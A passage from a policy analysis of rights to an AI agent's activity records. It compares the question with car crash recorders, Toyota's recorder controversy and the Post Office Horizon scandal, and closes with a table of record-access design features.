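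NHTSA's worry matters less for the specimen rule's right to telemetry, because access to a refund trace does not let a retailer issue commands to the agent. A law should keep access to read records separate from access to control the agent.

The 2013 law gave garages something that manufacturers were already giving to dealers, so nobody could say it was impossible, whereas the 2020 law depended on technology that the whole industry still had to design. A rule that gives deployers the records a vendor's own support staff can see would resemble the 2013 law. Requiring one trace identifier across all suppliers, as the specimen rule does, is closer to the 2020 law and would need a realistic deadline. Subaru's response also suggests that a vendor might withdraw a feature, or its whole product, from a small market.

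### Crash recorders

Most cars contain an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. US law does not require one, but since September 2012, federal rules have required any recorder that a manufacturer fits in a new light vehicle to store at least 15 items, including the car's speed, whether the driver was braking and whether the driver wore a seat belt. The manufacturer must also ensure that a tool for reading the data is on sale within 90 days of the first sale of the car.

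Toyota's history shows why access to the tool for reading records matters. In 2009 and 2010, many American drivers reported that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own. The cars had recorders, but Toyota used its own software to read them. The Associated Press reported in March 2010 that only one laptop in the United States could do so, and that Toyota had been inconsistent about releasing the results. Toyota then gave NHTSA devices for reading the recorders. NHTSA investigators found that the driver had not braked in most of the crashes they examined, which suggested that many had pressed the wrong pedal. That finding helped Toyota, and a vendor with a sound product may likewise gain from records that outsiders can read.

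Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee. Anyone else needs that person's consent or a court order, with a few exceptions such as emergency medical care and federal safety investigations. In practice, most owners have to pay someone to read the data, because a professional kit costs thousands of dollars. Manufacturers have few secrets to protect, since the recording rules cover only a short list of physical measurements.

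Under this approach, recorders became common even though nobody was required to fit them. In 2012 NHTSA proposed making them compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 after finding that 99.6% of new light vehicles from model year 2017 had compliant recorders. Manufacturers had their own reasons to install them, including research and defending against lawsuits, so the rules may have done more to make the data readable than to get it recorded.

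NHTSA found that the five seconds of pre-crash data it had asked for were not enough, because research showed that they often missed the start of the driver's reaction. In December 2024 it extended the period to 20 seconds for future cars. Similarly, a record of only the final tool call in the refund trace would omit the hand-off four seconds earlier.

Agents differ from cars in two ways. A crash is a sudden physical event that can trigger the recorder automatically, while a bad refund looks like any other refund unless somebody has set a limit. Also, a car's owner has the recorder in the car, while a hosted agent's records are all on the vendor's servers. The Driver Privacy Act does not cover data that the car has already sent to its manufacturer. In 2024, The New York Times reported that General Motors had been sharing customers' driving data with companies that sold it to insurers, and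 owning the recorder did not help those drivers. A law giving the deployer of a hosted agent ownership of a recorder would likewise achieve nothing without a right to retrieve the data.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

The Post Office in Britain began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches in 1999. A company that later became part of Fujitsu built and ran it. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as independent businesses, entered their sales and payments in Horizon, and the Post Office held them responsible if a branch had less cash than Horizon showed. The public inquiry led by Wyn Williams reported in 2025 that British courts had convicted about 1,000 people in cases that relied on Horizon data.

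Many of the shortfalls were not real. In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a case brought by about 550 sub-postmasters, the High Court found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. It also found that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Some of the transactions they inserted would have looked as if the sub-postmaster had entered them.

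Fujitsu kept a detailed audit record of what each branch's terminals had done, but sub-postmasters could not search it. They had printed reports and several weeks of their own transactions, which the court found were not enough to work out what had caused a shortfall. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for the audit data, but by the mid-2000s its contract covered only 720 requests a year, or roughly one for every 20 of its 14,000 or so branches. Fujitsu charged for any more.

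The Post Office often prosecuted people without requesting the audit data. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in a Hampshire village, pleaded guilty to false accounting over a shortfall of about £36,000. When the Court of Appeal quashed her conviction and 38 others in *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), it found nothing to suggest that anyone had obtained the audit data in her case. No one had proved that money was missing, either. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, which the defendants could not get.

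Seema Misra did ask for it. She was accused of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and the Post Office gave her expert data for only part of the period in the charge. A jury convicted her in October 2010, and she went to prison while pregnant. Shortly before the trial, staff at Fujitsu and the Post Office had been discussing a bug that caused false balances at about 60 branches, but her defence did not learn of it. (Her branch had used an earlier version of Horizon.)

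The ordinary records could also mislead people who read them honestly. In October 2012, Horizon automatically cancelled the payment of a £76.09 phone bill at a branch in Lepton, Yorkshire, after a connection failed. The data that the Post Office normally used appeared to show that the sub-postmaster had cancelled it. Helen Rose, a Post Office analyst, found from fuller data that Horizon had cancelled it, and warned in a 2013 report that the usual logs could mislead. This case is a strong argument for recording whether a person, a rule or another program took each action, since an agent may act through an employee's account.

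Horizon resembles a hosted agent. The supplier ran the system and held the best record of its behaviour, the customer paid for limited access to that record, and others were harmed when the system failed. Horizon was conventional software, but a court deciding whether a manager or an agent had approved a refund could face the same difficulty.

But the case does not straightforwardly support a right for deployers, because the Post Office was the deployer. Like a bank under DORA, it had a contractual right to records, and it could have paid for more. Its main failure was not wanting to investigate a system it was publicly defending. A furniture retailer that accused an employee of stealing €840 might have the same reason not to investigate. The employee too would need a right to the trace, or at least a rule barring the retailer from relying on the vendor's records without disclosing them in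 full.

Records of one branch's transactions would not have been enough either. In *Bates*, the experts relied heavily on Fujitsu's own lists of known errors and support reports, which showed the same faults appearing at different branches. The Post Office at first resisted disclosing the main list. The specimen rule covers only a deployer's own runs, so it would not reveal a fault that the vendor had already found at another customer. Revealing that fault would require the duty to report known faults, which the Copilot case also supports.

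### Design features and results

The table lists features that accompanied good or bad results in these cases. Most entries rest on one or two examples, and other causes usually contributed too, so the entries give reasons to prefer one design over another but don't prove that it would work for agents.

| Design question | Went with success | Went with failure |
|---|---|---|
| How much must the record contain? | Crash recorders: 15 items, which the regulator later extended | Federal memorandum of 2021: so much data that most agencies missed the deadline |
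| What must the supplier provide? | Massachusetts, 2013: the information dealers already had | Massachusetts, 2020: a platform that did not yet exist |
| Can outsiders read it? | Crash recorders: a reading tool must be on sale | Toyota before 2010: one laptop in the country |
| Who has the right to it? | Crash recorders: the car's owner, or anyone with a court order | Horizon: the Post Office, but not the people it accused |
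| What does access cost? | Massachusetts, 2013: fair terms for garages | Horizon: a yearly allowance, then a charge |
| Does reading bring control? | Massachusetts compromise: a short-range connection | Massachusetts, 2020: remote access that the safety regulator opposed |
| Does anyone have to read it? | Card rules since 2025: automated daily review, though its effect is unproven | Memorial Healthcare: a year of misuse that nobody noticed |
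| Must the supplier report known faults? | No example among these cases | Horizon: defendants did not learn of bugs found at other branches |
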